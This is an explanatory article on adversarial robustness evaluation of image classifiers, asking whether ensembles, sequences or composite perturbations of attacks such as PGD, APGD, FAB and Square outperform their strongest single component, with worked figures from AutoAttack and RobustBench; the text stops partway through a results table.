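# Do composed adversarial attacks outperform their strongest single component?

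## Robust accuracy, attacks and three ways to combine them

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. Researchers use attacks mostly to measure robustness. Exact verification does not scale to large networks, so they attack a network and count the images on which the attack fails. A weak attack makes the network look more robust than it is, and many defenses that seemed strong when published failed against more careful attacks. One response is to combine attacks, in the hope that together they find failures that each would miss alone. Whether a combination beats the best single attack, and by how much, depends on what one measures and how one combines the attacks.

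### What robust accuracy measures

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each color channel of each pixel, and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, where each image has 3,072 numbers.

An adversarial example for an image x with correct label y is an image x + δ that the classifier assigns to some other class, where the size of δ is at most a fixed limit ε, called the perturbation budget. Size is measured with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single color value, so an attacker may alter every pixel but no value by more than ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, so an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over all of them. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues,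 2020) uses the customary budgets of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, which contains larger photographs. Image files store each color value in 256 levels, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most eight levels, which should not change the true label.

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget. Computing that share is intractable in general, and for ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budgets it is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. Papers instead report the share of images still classified correctly after a particular attack. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a better attack might succeed where this one failed, so the reported figure is an upper bound on the true value. Later attacks can lower this bound but cannot raise it.

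Suppose a model classifies 8,700 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly and an attack fools it on 4,000 of those. Its robust accuracy is at most 47%. If another attack then fools it on 30 of the remaining 4,700, the bound drops by 0.01 percentage points per image, to 46.7%. Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these are usually much looser, and the literature on attacks mostly leaves them aside. It also mostly assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the model completely and can compute its gradients.

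### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks derive from projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the standard method.

1. Choose an objective L that rises as the classifier's answer gets worse, and a starting point, either x itself or a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the image. For each of the image's numbers, its sign gives the direction that raises L.
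3. Take a step. Under an ℓ∞ budget every number moves by the same amount η in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under ℓ2 the whole image moves along the gradient, rescaled to a fixed length.
4. Project, which means moving the result back to the nearest image that respects the budget and has all its values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from the gradient computation for a fixed number of iterations.

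For ℓ∞ the update is

xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + η · sign ∇L(xₖ) ),

where P is the projection. Take a color value of 100 (out of 255), a budget of eight levels and a step of two. If the gradient keeps the same sign, the value climbs to 108 in four steps. The fifth step takes it to 110 and the projection returns it to 108. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the one-step version, with a single step of size ε.

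PGD's result depends on its starting point, so attackers often restart it from several random points and keep any success. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. Taken without qualification, this implies that combining several gradient attacks would be nearly pointless, but the experiment used only one objective. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many of PGD's failures to that objective and to the fixed step size.

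### The four parts of AutoAttack

AutoAttack, a package of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance, became the standard test. In its original evaluation, nearly every model had lower robust accuracy than previously published.

| Part | Objective | How it searches | Standard settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | cross-entropy | gradient steps within the budget | 1 run of 100 iterations |
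| APGD-T | targeted difference-of-logits ratio | gradient steps within the budget | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| FAB-T | size of the perturbation | gradient steps along the decision boundary | 9 target classes, 100 iterations each |
| Square | margin between the true class and the best wrong class | random changes, no gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

**APGD.** Auto-PGD (APGD) replaces PGD's hand-picked step size with a rule. It starts with a step of 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one move, and decides at checkpoints whether to halve it. In a 100-iteration run, the checkpoints are at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the objective, or if it did not halve the step at the last checkpoint and the best value found has not improved since. After each halving,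 the search resumes from the best image so far. Each move is a weighted sum of the new gradient step (75%) and the previous move (25%), a form of momentum. The long first stretch explores the permitted region with big steps, and the later stretches refine what it found.

**The objectives.** Write z_y for the logit of the true class. The usual objective is the cross-entropy,

CE = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

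which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class. Its weakness is scale. Take a four-class model with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, the true class first. The model gives the true class a probability of about 0.86, and the gradient of CE is informative. Now multiply all the logits by 100. Every prediction stays the same, so the model is exactly as vulnerable as before, but the probability of the true class now differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds that difference to zero, the gradient vanishes with it, and PGD has nothing to follow.

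An older alternative is the Carlini–Wagner or CW objective, −z_y + max zᵢ, with the maximum over the wrong classes. It measures directly how close the model is to changing its answer, but it too grows and shrinks with the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein divide it by another difference of logits. With s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ ≥ s₄ for the four highest logits in order, their difference-of-logits ratio is

DLR = −( z_y − max zᵢ ) / ( s₁ − s₃ ).

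In the four-class example this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, before and after the multiplication by 100. The value is positive only when the model is wrong.

**Targeted runs.** An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted one steers the image toward one chosen wrong class t. APGD-T does this for nine classes in turn, those with the highest logits on the original image apart from the true class, and counts a success if any of the nine runs fools the model. On CIFAR-10 that covers every wrong class. The objective becomes

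DLR-T = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( s₁ − (s₃ + s₄)/2 ).

The denominator has to change because the old one would equal the numerator if the target were in third place, making the objective constant at −1.

**FAB.** The fast adaptive boundary attack, from Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, turns the problem around. It has no budget to stay within and searches for the smallest change that alters the label. At the current image it replaces the curved boundary between the true class c and another class l with a flat one, using the gradients. The distance to that flat boundary is

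| z_l − z_c | / ‖ ∇z_l − ∇z_c ‖,

where the denominator uses the 1-norm for ℓ∞ perturbations and the 2-norm for ℓ2. FAB projects both the current image and the original onto the flat boundary, takes a weighted average of the two projections, which keeps the search near the original, and overshoots a little to get across. Once the model misclassifies the result, FAB moves the image a tenth of the way back toward the original and continues, so that it finds smaller and smaller perturbations. A short interpolation at the end trims the best one further. The attack counts as a success at budget ε if the smallest perturbation it found is no larger than ε, which means that one run gives a figure for every budget at once. Multiplying all logits by a constant changes neither the distance formula nor the result. AutoAttack uses the targeted form, FAB-T, because the untargeted one needs gradients for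 all classes at every step, and with ImageNet's thousand classes the cost is prohibitive.

**Square.** *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses only the model's output scores, without gradients. The ℓ∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε in each color channel. It then picks a square at a random position, resets the perturbation inside it to +ε or −ε in each channel, and queries the model. It keeps the change only if the margin between the true class and the best wrong class has shrunk. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. Because every shift is +ε or −ε, almost every color value stays at the edge of the budget, where successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie.

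### Adversarial training and gradient masking

The models that matter most for the question of composition owe their robustness to adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem of two nested parts:

minimize over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights. The inner maximum is an attack. In practice one runs PGD on each batch of training images, then updates the weights so that the network classifies the attacked images correctly, and repeats this for the whole of training. The network becomes resistant to the perturbations it trained on. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection under other measures of distance.

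Other defenses work by making the attacker's gradients misleading or unusable, which is called gradient masking. The gradient near an image no longer points toward adversarial examples, so PGD fails to find them even though they still exist. The model with logits multiplied by 100 is a simple case. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defense's design can cause this. Non-differentiable operations or numerical instability can leave the gradient missing or wrong, randomness at test time makes any single gradient an unreliable sample, and very deep or looped computation makes gradients vanish or explode. They examined nine defenses from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on such effects. They broke six of these completely and one partially. They judged that adversarial training does not cause gradient masking.

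Gradient masking also has recognizable symptoms. A gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient-based one, a single-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and random sampling should not find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. If any of these happens, the gradient-based attack probably failed for some reason other than the model's robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) shows that the problem persists. It plots the loss around an image for a newer defense and finds a surface full of spikes and local minima, which becomes much smoother when the model's random preprocessing is switched off.

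A gain from combining attacks therefore means something different on a model with masked gradients than on an adversarially trained one. On the masked model, adding Square to PGD may only correct a failed measurement. On the adversarially trained model, PGD already works, so an additional attack helps only if it finds adversarial examples for inputs where PGD found none.

### What RobustBench records

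Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public leaderboard, to make such measurements comparable. It accepts only models that have generally nonzero gradients, produce deterministic outputs, and run no optimization loop when they classify. These restrictions exclude most defenses on which standard attacks fail for reasons other than the model's robustness.

Each RobustBench entry lists the model's accuracy on unaltered images, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and a "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other recorded evaluation. If the two robust accuracies differ, a note identifies the attack responsible. It may be AutoAttack plus a further targeted attack, an attack adapted to the particular defense, or perturbations computed on a related model. Another column flags AutoAttack figures that may be unreliable. One trigger for the flag is a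 drop in robust accuracy of more than 0.2 points when Square runs after the gradient attacks, which is a symptom of gradient masking. The RobustBench documentation calls the best known value the figure of interest and treats AutoAttack and adapted attacks as complementary.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) reports that the ranking still relied on AutoAttack in mid-2026, and objects that a fixed set of attacks provides no evidence of how close it comes to the true worst case. The same objection applies to the "best known" column, which gives a tighter upper bound on robust accuracy but is still an unknown distance above the true value.

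### Ensemble, attack sequence, composite perturbation

People who speak of combining attacks mean at least three different things, and the guarantees differ.

An **ensemble** runs several attacks separately on each image and counts a success if any of them succeeds. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, called this attack bundling and illustrated it with two images, where one attack fools the model only on image 1 and another only on image 2. Robust accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, so reporting the better attack still gives 50%. Keeping the better result for each image gives the true robust accuracy, 0%. With n images and n attacks that each succeed on only one image, different for each attack, the best single attack leaves robust accuracy at (n − 1)/n, while the ensemble reduces it to 0.

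An ensemble breaks every image that at least one of its attacks breaks, so it is always at least as strong as its strongest attack. Its advantage over that attack is the share of images that the strongest attack misses and another attack breaks. If the weaker attacks succeed only where the strongest does, the advantage is zero, however different their methods are. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of guidelines for testing defenses, also recommends combining attack results image by image.

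The guarantee covers only the component attacks as they ran, so a single attack given the whole ensemble's computing time might still do better. It also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same image. A randomized model may correctly classify an image that it misclassified earlier.

The distinction between an ensemble and a single attack is partly a convention. Goodfellow points out that n random restarts of PGD amount to n bundled attacks, and the same is true of APGD-T's nine targeted runs. The workable rule is to count one algorithm with one objective and fixed settings as a single attack, and to state its restarts and targets.

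In an **attack sequence**, each attack starts from the image that the previous one produced. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) writes this as nested functions, A_N(… A₂(A₁(x))), and presents CAA, a method that searches for good sequences automatically. Because the changes accumulate, CAA clips or rescales the total perturbation between attacks to fit one overall budget. AutoAttack also runs its attacks in order, but it is not a sequence in this sense because each attack starts from the original image. It drops the images that one attack has broken and passes the rest to the next, as *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues) describes. This filtering only saves time.

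Unlike an ensemble, a sequence of attacks isn't guaranteed to do at least as well as its strongest component. Suppose an image is a single number, 0, the budget is 1, and the model errs only between 0.4 and 0.6. Two attacks each increase the number by 0.5. Either attack alone reaches 0.5 and succeeds, but running one after the other reaches 1.0, where the model is right. Keeping the intermediate image, 0.5, solves this case. Mao and colleagues keep all intermediate results and pool them, so their method is part sequence and part ensemble.

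Keeping intermediate results makes a sequence at least as strong as its first attack and every shorter sequence it begins with, but not necessarily as strong as its later attacks run alone. If the first attack moves the number from 0 to 0.3 and the second adds 0.5, the sequence fails at both 0.3 and 0.8, while the second attack alone would have succeeded at 0.5. To match all its parts, the sequence would also have to run each of them from the original image.

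A **composite perturbation** combines different kinds of change to an image rather than different attack algorithms. In *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) alter an image's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation and add ℓ∞ pixel noise, each within its own interval. Each color or rotation setting starts at a random value in its interval, and PGD-style steps then adjust it to raise the loss. The method also learns the order of the changes, which matters because each change acts on the output of the one before. It keeps a table of weights for which change goes in which position, improves the weights by gradient steps on a blended image, and rounds them to a definite order. Hsiung and colleagues also call their method "composite adversarial attack", which Mao and colleagues had already used for CAA, so "composite semantic attack" is less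 likely to cause confusion.

Ensembles and sequences under a single ℓ∞ budget search the same set of permitted images as their component attacks, so any drop in robust accuracy comes from better searching. A composite perturbation enlarges that set. For example, rotating an image by a few degrees can change many pixels by far more than 8/255, which an ℓ∞ attack is not allowed to do and which the images used to train an ℓ∞-robust model did not include. Lower accuracy under a composite perturbation may therefore result only from the larger set of permitted images.

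## What the strongest single attack is and how a gain over it is measured

The "strongest" attack can mean the one that does best on average over many models, chosen before the model under test is attacked, the one that turns out best on that model, or the best one for each image. An ensemble already picks the best attack for each image, so it can't improve on the third. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* warns that no attack is strongest on every model, because each relies on assumptions about the model.

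The size of a gain depends a lot on this choice. The table shows how many percentage points lower robust accuracy is under the whole of AutoAttack than under a single attack, for four of the models that Croce and Hein tested.

| Model | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Gain over APGD-CE | Gain over APGD-T | Gain over the best single attack on this model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 49.25% | 2.47 | 0.07 | 0.07 (APGD-T) |
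| Kim and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 34.22% | 22.42 | 1.71 | 1.19 (FAB-T) |
| Xiao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 18.50% | 21.49 | 13.84 | 1.94 (Square) |
| Zhang and colleagues, MNIST | 93.96% | 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.01 (Square) |

The Engstrom model is an ordinary adversarially trained network. Xiao and colleagues' defense makes the model's output discontinuous, so gradients are of little use in attacking it. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

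APGD-T is the natural choice if one attack must be fixed in advance. It most often gave the lowest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it was within 12 points of the best attack on every model. APGD-CE, FAB-T and Square trailed the best attack by as much as 89, 59 and 70 points, respectively. But Square was best or tied for best on all nine MNIST models, so the best fixed choice depends on the dataset.

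The gain over APGD-T is the relevant figure for someone who has run APGD-T and is deciding whether to run the other three attacks. The last column shows whether the attacks complement each other on a particular model. Its baseline saves no computing time, because finding the best attack requires running all four.

### The arithmetic of the gain

The composition gain is the robust accuracy under the best single attack on the model minus the robust accuracy under the combination. Write c(a, x) = 1 if the model still classifies image x correctly after attack a, and 0 if it does not. Then

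robust accuracy under a = average over x of c(a, x),

robust accuracy under the ensemble = average over x of [ minimum over a of c(a, x) ].

If a is the strongest attack, subtracting the second line from the first gives the share of test images on which a fails and another attack succeeds. Images that the model gets wrong without any attack cancel out.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Attack A breaks 400 of them and attack B breaks 390, so robust accuracy is 50% under A and 51% under B. If 388 images are broken by both attacks, B breaks two that A misses, and the gain over A alone is 0.2 points. If only 200 are broken by both, B breaks 190 that A misses, and the gain is 19 points. A results table that lists the attacks separately would look the same in both cases, so you need the image-by-image results to measure the gain.

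If A and B succeeded independently, they would share about 173 images, so the 19-point case is close to what unrelated attacks would produce. Real attacks overlap far more. On the Engstrom model, APGD-T breaks 3,771 images and FAB-T breaks 3,722. If the two were independent, FAB-T would break about 2,100 images that APGD-T does not. The actual number is at most seven, because APGD-CE, FAB-T and Square together add only seven images to those APGD-T breaks. APGD-T also breaks nearly every image that any of the other three breaks, even though FAB-T searches in a quite different way.

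An attack sequence can miss images that its strongest part breaks, so the formula for its gain needs a second term. The gain is the share of images that only the sequence breaks minus the share that only its strongest part breaks, and it can be negative. For a composite perturbation, a like-for-like baseline would have to search the same enlarged set of perturbed images.

Percentage points can also mislead when robust accuracy is near zero. On a defense by Mustafa and colleagues, robust accuracy is 0.71% under FAB-T and 0.28% under AutoAttack. The difference is only 0.43 points, but it means that AutoAttack succeeds on 43 of the 71 images on which FAB-T failed.

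### How many images a gain rests on

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a gain of 0.07 points is seven images. Because both attacks ran on the same images, only the images on which they disagree help show which is stronger. The usual 95% margin of error is much larger than the gain, at about one point either way for a robust accuracy near 49%, but it applies to each accuracy separately and not to the difference. It reflects which images happened to be in the test set, and an unusually easy set would raise both accuracies but largely preserve the difference between them.

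In the example with 1,000 images, A beats B by one percentage point in both versions. When both attacks break the same 388 images, A alone breaks another 12 and B alone another 2. Two equally strong attacks would split 14 disagreements that unevenly only about once in 80 tries, so A is probably stronger. When they share 200 images, A alone breaks another 200 and B alone another 190, a difference that chance could easily produce. The choice of strongest attack is then nearly arbitrary, and the gain from combining the two is very large.

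An ensemble breaks every image that any one of its component attacks breaks, so the two can differ only on images that the ensemble breaks and the component doesn't. The count of seven such images on the Engstrom model is exact for this test set. For new images of the same kind, it is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 14 per 10,000, or 0.03 to 0.14 points. Croce and Hein used only 1,000 images for ImageNet, where AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy from 27.7% under APGD-T to 27.6%. That difference is a single image, so the true gain could be close to zero or more than half a point.

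An ensemble's gain cannot be negative, so a small gain is weak evidence that its attacks complement each other. Rerunning a single attack from other random starting points would usually break a few more images too. On the Engstrom model, Croce and Hein got 51.72% from one run of APGD-CE and 51.52% with five restarts. The restarts broke 20 more images, while adding three other attacks to APGD-T breaks seven more. The comparison somewhat favors restarts, because APGD-CE is weaker than APGD-T and leaves more images to break, but it gives an idea of how much repetition alone can add.

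### What equal compute requires

The size of the gain depends on counting APGD-T's nine targeted runs as one attack. If each target class counted as a separate attack, part of APGD-T's strength would count as a gain from composition. The untargeted version of the same attack, with five restarts, leaves the Kim and Wang model at 48.41% accuracy, compared with 35.93% for APGD-T. AutoAttack gains about 14 points over the untargeted version and 1.71 points over APGD-T.

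A better test than relabeling is to give the single attack as much computation as the whole combination and then compare them. Iterations are a poor measure of computation because some attacks pass through the model twice per iteration and others run restarts or internal searches. *Adversarial Frontiers* counts forward and backward passes together and sets one total for the ensemble.

The single attack must also be able to use the extra computation. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size stops improving after a few iterations, so running ten times as many would strengthen it little. APGD does benefit from more iterations. The extra computation can also sensibly go to more restarts or more target classes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests checking that doubling the number of iterations does not raise the success rate. If it does, the baseline had not converged,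 and some of the composed attack's apparent gain may come from stopping the baseline too early.

Extra computation made little difference in one case and a large difference in another. Qin and colleagues evaluated their model with a variant of PGD, using 180 restarts and 200 iterations, and reported a robust accuracy of 52.81%. AutoAttack gives 52.84% and APGD-T alone gives 52.85%, so neither the many restarts nor the three additional attacks changed much. On Xiao and colleagues' defense, Croce and Hein reran Square with ten restarts and 10,000 queries instead of one run of 5,000. Robust accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, far below AutoAttack's 18.50%. The 8.0% comes from only 500 images, but sampling error is much too small to explain a ten-point difference. Square used more computation here than all of AutoAttack, so this isn't an equal-compute comparison either. But it shows that AutoAttack's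 1.94-point gain over the standard Square run is weak evidence that the evaluation needed more varied attacks rather than more computation.

Equal compute also removes the guarantee that an ensemble is at least as strong as its strongest attack, because that guarantee assumes the strongest attack runs in full. Under a fixed total, queries used on other attacks leave fewer for the strongest one, so the ensemble can end up weaker. Splitting the queries evenly is rarely best. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, some attacks warranted only 100 or 200 of the 1,000 permitted queries, because further searching seldom improved their results.

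An evaluator can use the gain at standard settings to see what the extra attacks add to a run already made, and the gain at equal compute to see whether different attacks found more than one attack would have with the same compute.

### When the baseline is badly implemented

A gain can also come from faulty or badly configured code. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' original authors. They capped each attack at 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. Their score, called optimality, uses the curve of robust accuracy as the perturbation budget grows:

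optimality = ( ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve ) / ( ρε₀ − area under the best curve ),

where ρ is the accuracy on unaltered images. The best curve takes, for each image, the smallest successful perturbation that any tested attack found, and ε₀ is the budget at which this curve reaches zero. An attack that matches the entire pool on every image scores 100%.

Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, the original code for APGD averaged 97.5%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a widely used library, averaged 77.5%. On an adversarially trained model, they scored 98.4% and 63.5%, respectively. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, the original code averaged 90.9% and the ART version averaged 26%.

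Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap to ART's default of starting APGD from five random points, whereas the original starts from one. APGD works at a fixed perturbation budget, so the benchmark had to run it repeatedly to find the smallest budget at which it succeeds. The extra starts used up the permitted passes before this search reached the small budgets. Extra starts should help at a single budget such as 8/255 with no cap on passes, so ART's version need not be this far behind in an ordinary robustness test.

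Implementations of the same attack also differed for reasons other than restarts. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD scored 39.1% and the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy as its default objective, while AdvLib used the difference-of-logits ratio. The TorchAttacks version stopped after one forward pass, without computing any gradient, when it received images in batches. It performed as well as the original when given one image at a time.

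If a paper runs its baseline with code that has such a problem and its combination with code that doesn't, the measured gain comes from the difference in code. The same can happen inside an ensemble, where a defective APGD leaves the other attacks images that a working one would have broken. Running the baseline on a model with a published result for the same attack would expose most of these failures. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) cite the fall from 90.9% to 26% as a warning to check implementations before relying on them. They also point out that without a limit on computation, restarts and internal tuning unfairly favor the attacks that use more of it.

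A well-implemented single attack can come very close to the per-image best. On the adversarially trained model, the original code for APGD-T reached 99.8% optimality, measured against a pool of 33 ℓ∞ implementations. On Xiao and colleagues' more unusual defense, the best implementation reached only 95.8%. Optimality is measured across all perturbation budgets, so these scores can't be converted into points of robust accuracy at 8/255, but they suggest that combining attacks can help more against Xiao and colleagues' defense.

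### The ceiling on any gain

When a model has a proven lower bound on robust accuracy, further attacks can lower its accuracy by at most the gap between that bound and the lowest accuracy attacks have reached so far. Croce and Hein's evaluation includes one such model, the MNIST classifier in the table, with a budget of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy is 93.96% under AutoAttack and provably at least 93.32% under any attack within that budget, so no other attack or combination can lower it by more than another 0.64 points, or 64 of the 10,000 test images.

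The model comes from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Its training method relies partly on interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values for each pixel through the network instead of a single image. If one pixel can lie between 0.4 and 0.6, another between 0.1 and 0.3, and a unit computes twice the first minus the second, the unit's output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives bounds on the differences between the final logits. If the true class's logit stays above every other logit throughout these bounds, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction.

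Such bounds are conservative because they ignore dependencies between units. If two units compute the same number, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as if they varied independently and returns a wider range. Some of the 64 images may therefore be safe even though the method cannot prove it, and the remaining room for attacks may be smaller than 0.64 points.

Zhang and colleagues report similar pairs of figures for other models. For one CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, the proof guarantees a robust accuracy of 33.06% and PGD with 200 steps leaves 34.58%, so no attack can gain more than 1.52 points over PGD. In exchange for this certainty, the network classifies only about 46% of unaltered images correctly.

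The ceiling also depends on the method of proof. For another MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, interval bounds limit the error under attack to 10.68%. CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds, could guarantee only an error below 65.26%, because the network had been trained for interval bounds. Ordinary adversarial training doesn't prepare a network for either method and provides no guarantee of its own, so for a model like Engstrom and colleagues', there is no known maximum to compare with AutoAttack's seven extra images.

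## Keeping the best result of several attacks: AutoAttack against its own parts

An ensemble that runs all its attacks in full can't do worse than its strongest part, but it may do no better. People who expect it to do better usually point to the diversity of its attacks. Croce and Hein chose dissimilar attacks for AutoAttack and gave two reasons this should help. On some models, one attack fails badly while another works well. On others, two attacks reach similar robust accuracy but succeed on different images, so keeping the better result for each image beats either attack alone.

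The first reason is about choosing an attack. It would hold even if a single attack did all the work on each model, as long as it was not always the same attack. Only the second reason predicts a composition gain, and it amounts to this argument:

1. Strong attacks that work in different ways fail on different images.
2. On the model under test, such differences are common.
3. The ensemble therefore leaves clearly lower robust accuracy than any of its parts.

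A handful of images is enough to make the first premise true, so the argument depends on how common the differences are. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends combining results image by image but concedes that the strongest attack alone often comes very close to the combined result. *Adversarial Frontiers* restates the argument in 2026 and claims only that different attacks "may" complement each other.

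Attacks should also differ little in their results on a well-behaved model. If an image has adversarial examples at a distance of 3/255, any competent attack should find one within a budget of 8/255. Results should differ mainly on images whose nearest adversarial example lies just inside the budget, or where the loss surface causes one attack to fail but not another. Adversarially trained models should have few images of the second kind.

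### The parts in 2020

Croce and Hein's original evaluation lists the robust accuracy of 49 deterministic models under each part of AutoAttack, so readers can calculate the gain from combining them. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results.

| Model | Strongest single part | AutoAttack | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 59.54% (APGD-T) | 59.53% | 0.01 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 49.32% (APGD-T) | 49.25% | 0.07 |
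| Mądry and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 44.28% (APGD-T) | 44.04% | 0.24 |
| Kim and Wang, ℓ∞ | 35.41% (FAB-T) | 34.22% | 1.19 |
| Wang and Zhang, second model, ℓ∞ | 29.10% (FAB-T) | 26.93% | 2.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues, ℓ∞ | 20.44% (Square) | 18.50% | 1.94 |
| Five models trained for ℓ2 | 66.09% to 72.91% (APGD-T) | the same | 0.00 on each |

The evaluation covers 28 CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. The median gain over the strongest part was 0.05 points. On half of the models, the whole ensemble broke at most three more of the 10,000 images than the strongest part did. The gain was between 0.17 and 0.65 points on eight models and more than one point on five.

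Here too, the gain depends on the baseline. On Carmon and colleagues' model, AutoAttack gains 2.2 points over APGD-CE alone but 0.01 over APGD-T alone. Nearly all of the 2.2 points therefore come from APGD-T, which needs no ensemble.

The five models with gains above one point are the defenses by Xiao and colleagues and by Kim and Wang, both models by Wang and Zhang, and one by Zhang and Xu. The second Wang and Zhang model fits the diversity argument best. FAB-T and APGD-T reduce its robust accuracy to almost the same level, 29.10% and 29.73%, but the ensemble breaks 217 images that FAB-T misses and 280 that APGD-T misses.

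All five also look like models with misleading gradients. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of each by at least 23 points. On four of the five, plain PGD with a fixed step of 2ε did better than APGD, with both using cross-entropy, 100 iterations and five restarts. Steps that large hardly refine the search. PGD left the second Wang and Zhang model with 61.03% robust accuracy, against 67.77% for APGD, but it did worse than APGD on the Engstrom model. Croce and Hein suggest that such defenses distort the loss surface so much that a nearly random search works better than careful gradient steps.

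This weakens the general form of the diversity argument. A gradient-free attack that beats a gradient-based one is a symptom of gradient masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also applies this test to individual images, and says that only the gradient-free attack should succeed on very few of them. So if Square often succeeds where APGD fails, the more likely explanation is that APGD isn't working properly on that model.

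The component attacks can break different images even when a model shows no sign of masking. On the Mądry model, an ordinary adversarially trained network, AutoAttack breaks 24 more images (0.24 points) than its strongest component. But repeating a single attack gains about as much on this model too, since APGD-CE breaks 19 more images with five restarts than with one run.

On the five ℓ2 models, APGD-CE, FAB-T and Square broke no image that APGD-T had missed. All four attacks might still miss some of the same breakable images. *Adversarial Frontiers* allows a partial check, because its ensembles include other ℓ2 attacks and can use up to 12,000 queries per image. On four CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ2, robust accuracy under these ensembles was never lower than under AutoAttack and at most 0.1 points higher. On CIFAR-10 models trained for ℓ∞ but attacked under the same ℓ2 budget, it was up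 to 1.5 points lower than under AutoAttack. The lack of gain from adding attacks therefore seems to hold for models attacked with the kind of perturbation they were trained on, but not for ℓ2 attacks in general.

Attacks can also differ greatly in strength without complementing each other. On an MNIST model by Jang and colleagues, Square alone lowers accuracy to 88.00%, while the next strongest part, APGD-T, lowers it to 93.56%. AutoAttack lowers it to 87.99%, so the three gradient-based attacks together fool the model on only one image that Square misses. Across the nine MNIST models, AutoAttack lowers accuracy by at most 0.16 points more than its strongest part does.

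AutoAttack's reputation comes largely from how far it lowered the published robust accuracy of existing defenses. It found lower accuracy than published for 48 of the 49 models, and the drop was more than 10 points for 13 of them. APGD-T alone found lower accuracy than published for 45 models, with a drop of more than 10 points for the same 13. AutoAttack therefore did well mostly because it included a single attack that was stronger than those the defenses' developers had used.

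These figures are out of date, since the models are from 2018 to 2020. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, from Carmon and colleagues, had 59.53% robust accuracy. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, used a slightly weaker set of attacks and measured 74.1% for the model then at the top of RobustBench.

### The parts on newer models

Melis and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with four models and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Three of the models were adversarially trained and came from RobustBench. Two of these were convolutional networks whose training data included images from diffusion models, and the third was a vision transformer. The fourth model was Xiao and colleagues' defense, included as an example of masked gradients. Melis and colleagues added AutoAttack's parts one at a time in the standard order and recorded the success rate, the share of images for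 which at least one attack so far had found an adversarial example. Each percentage point added to the success rate lowers robust accuracy by one point.

| Model and norm | APGD-CE | with APGD-T | with FAB-T | with Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ℓ∞ | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
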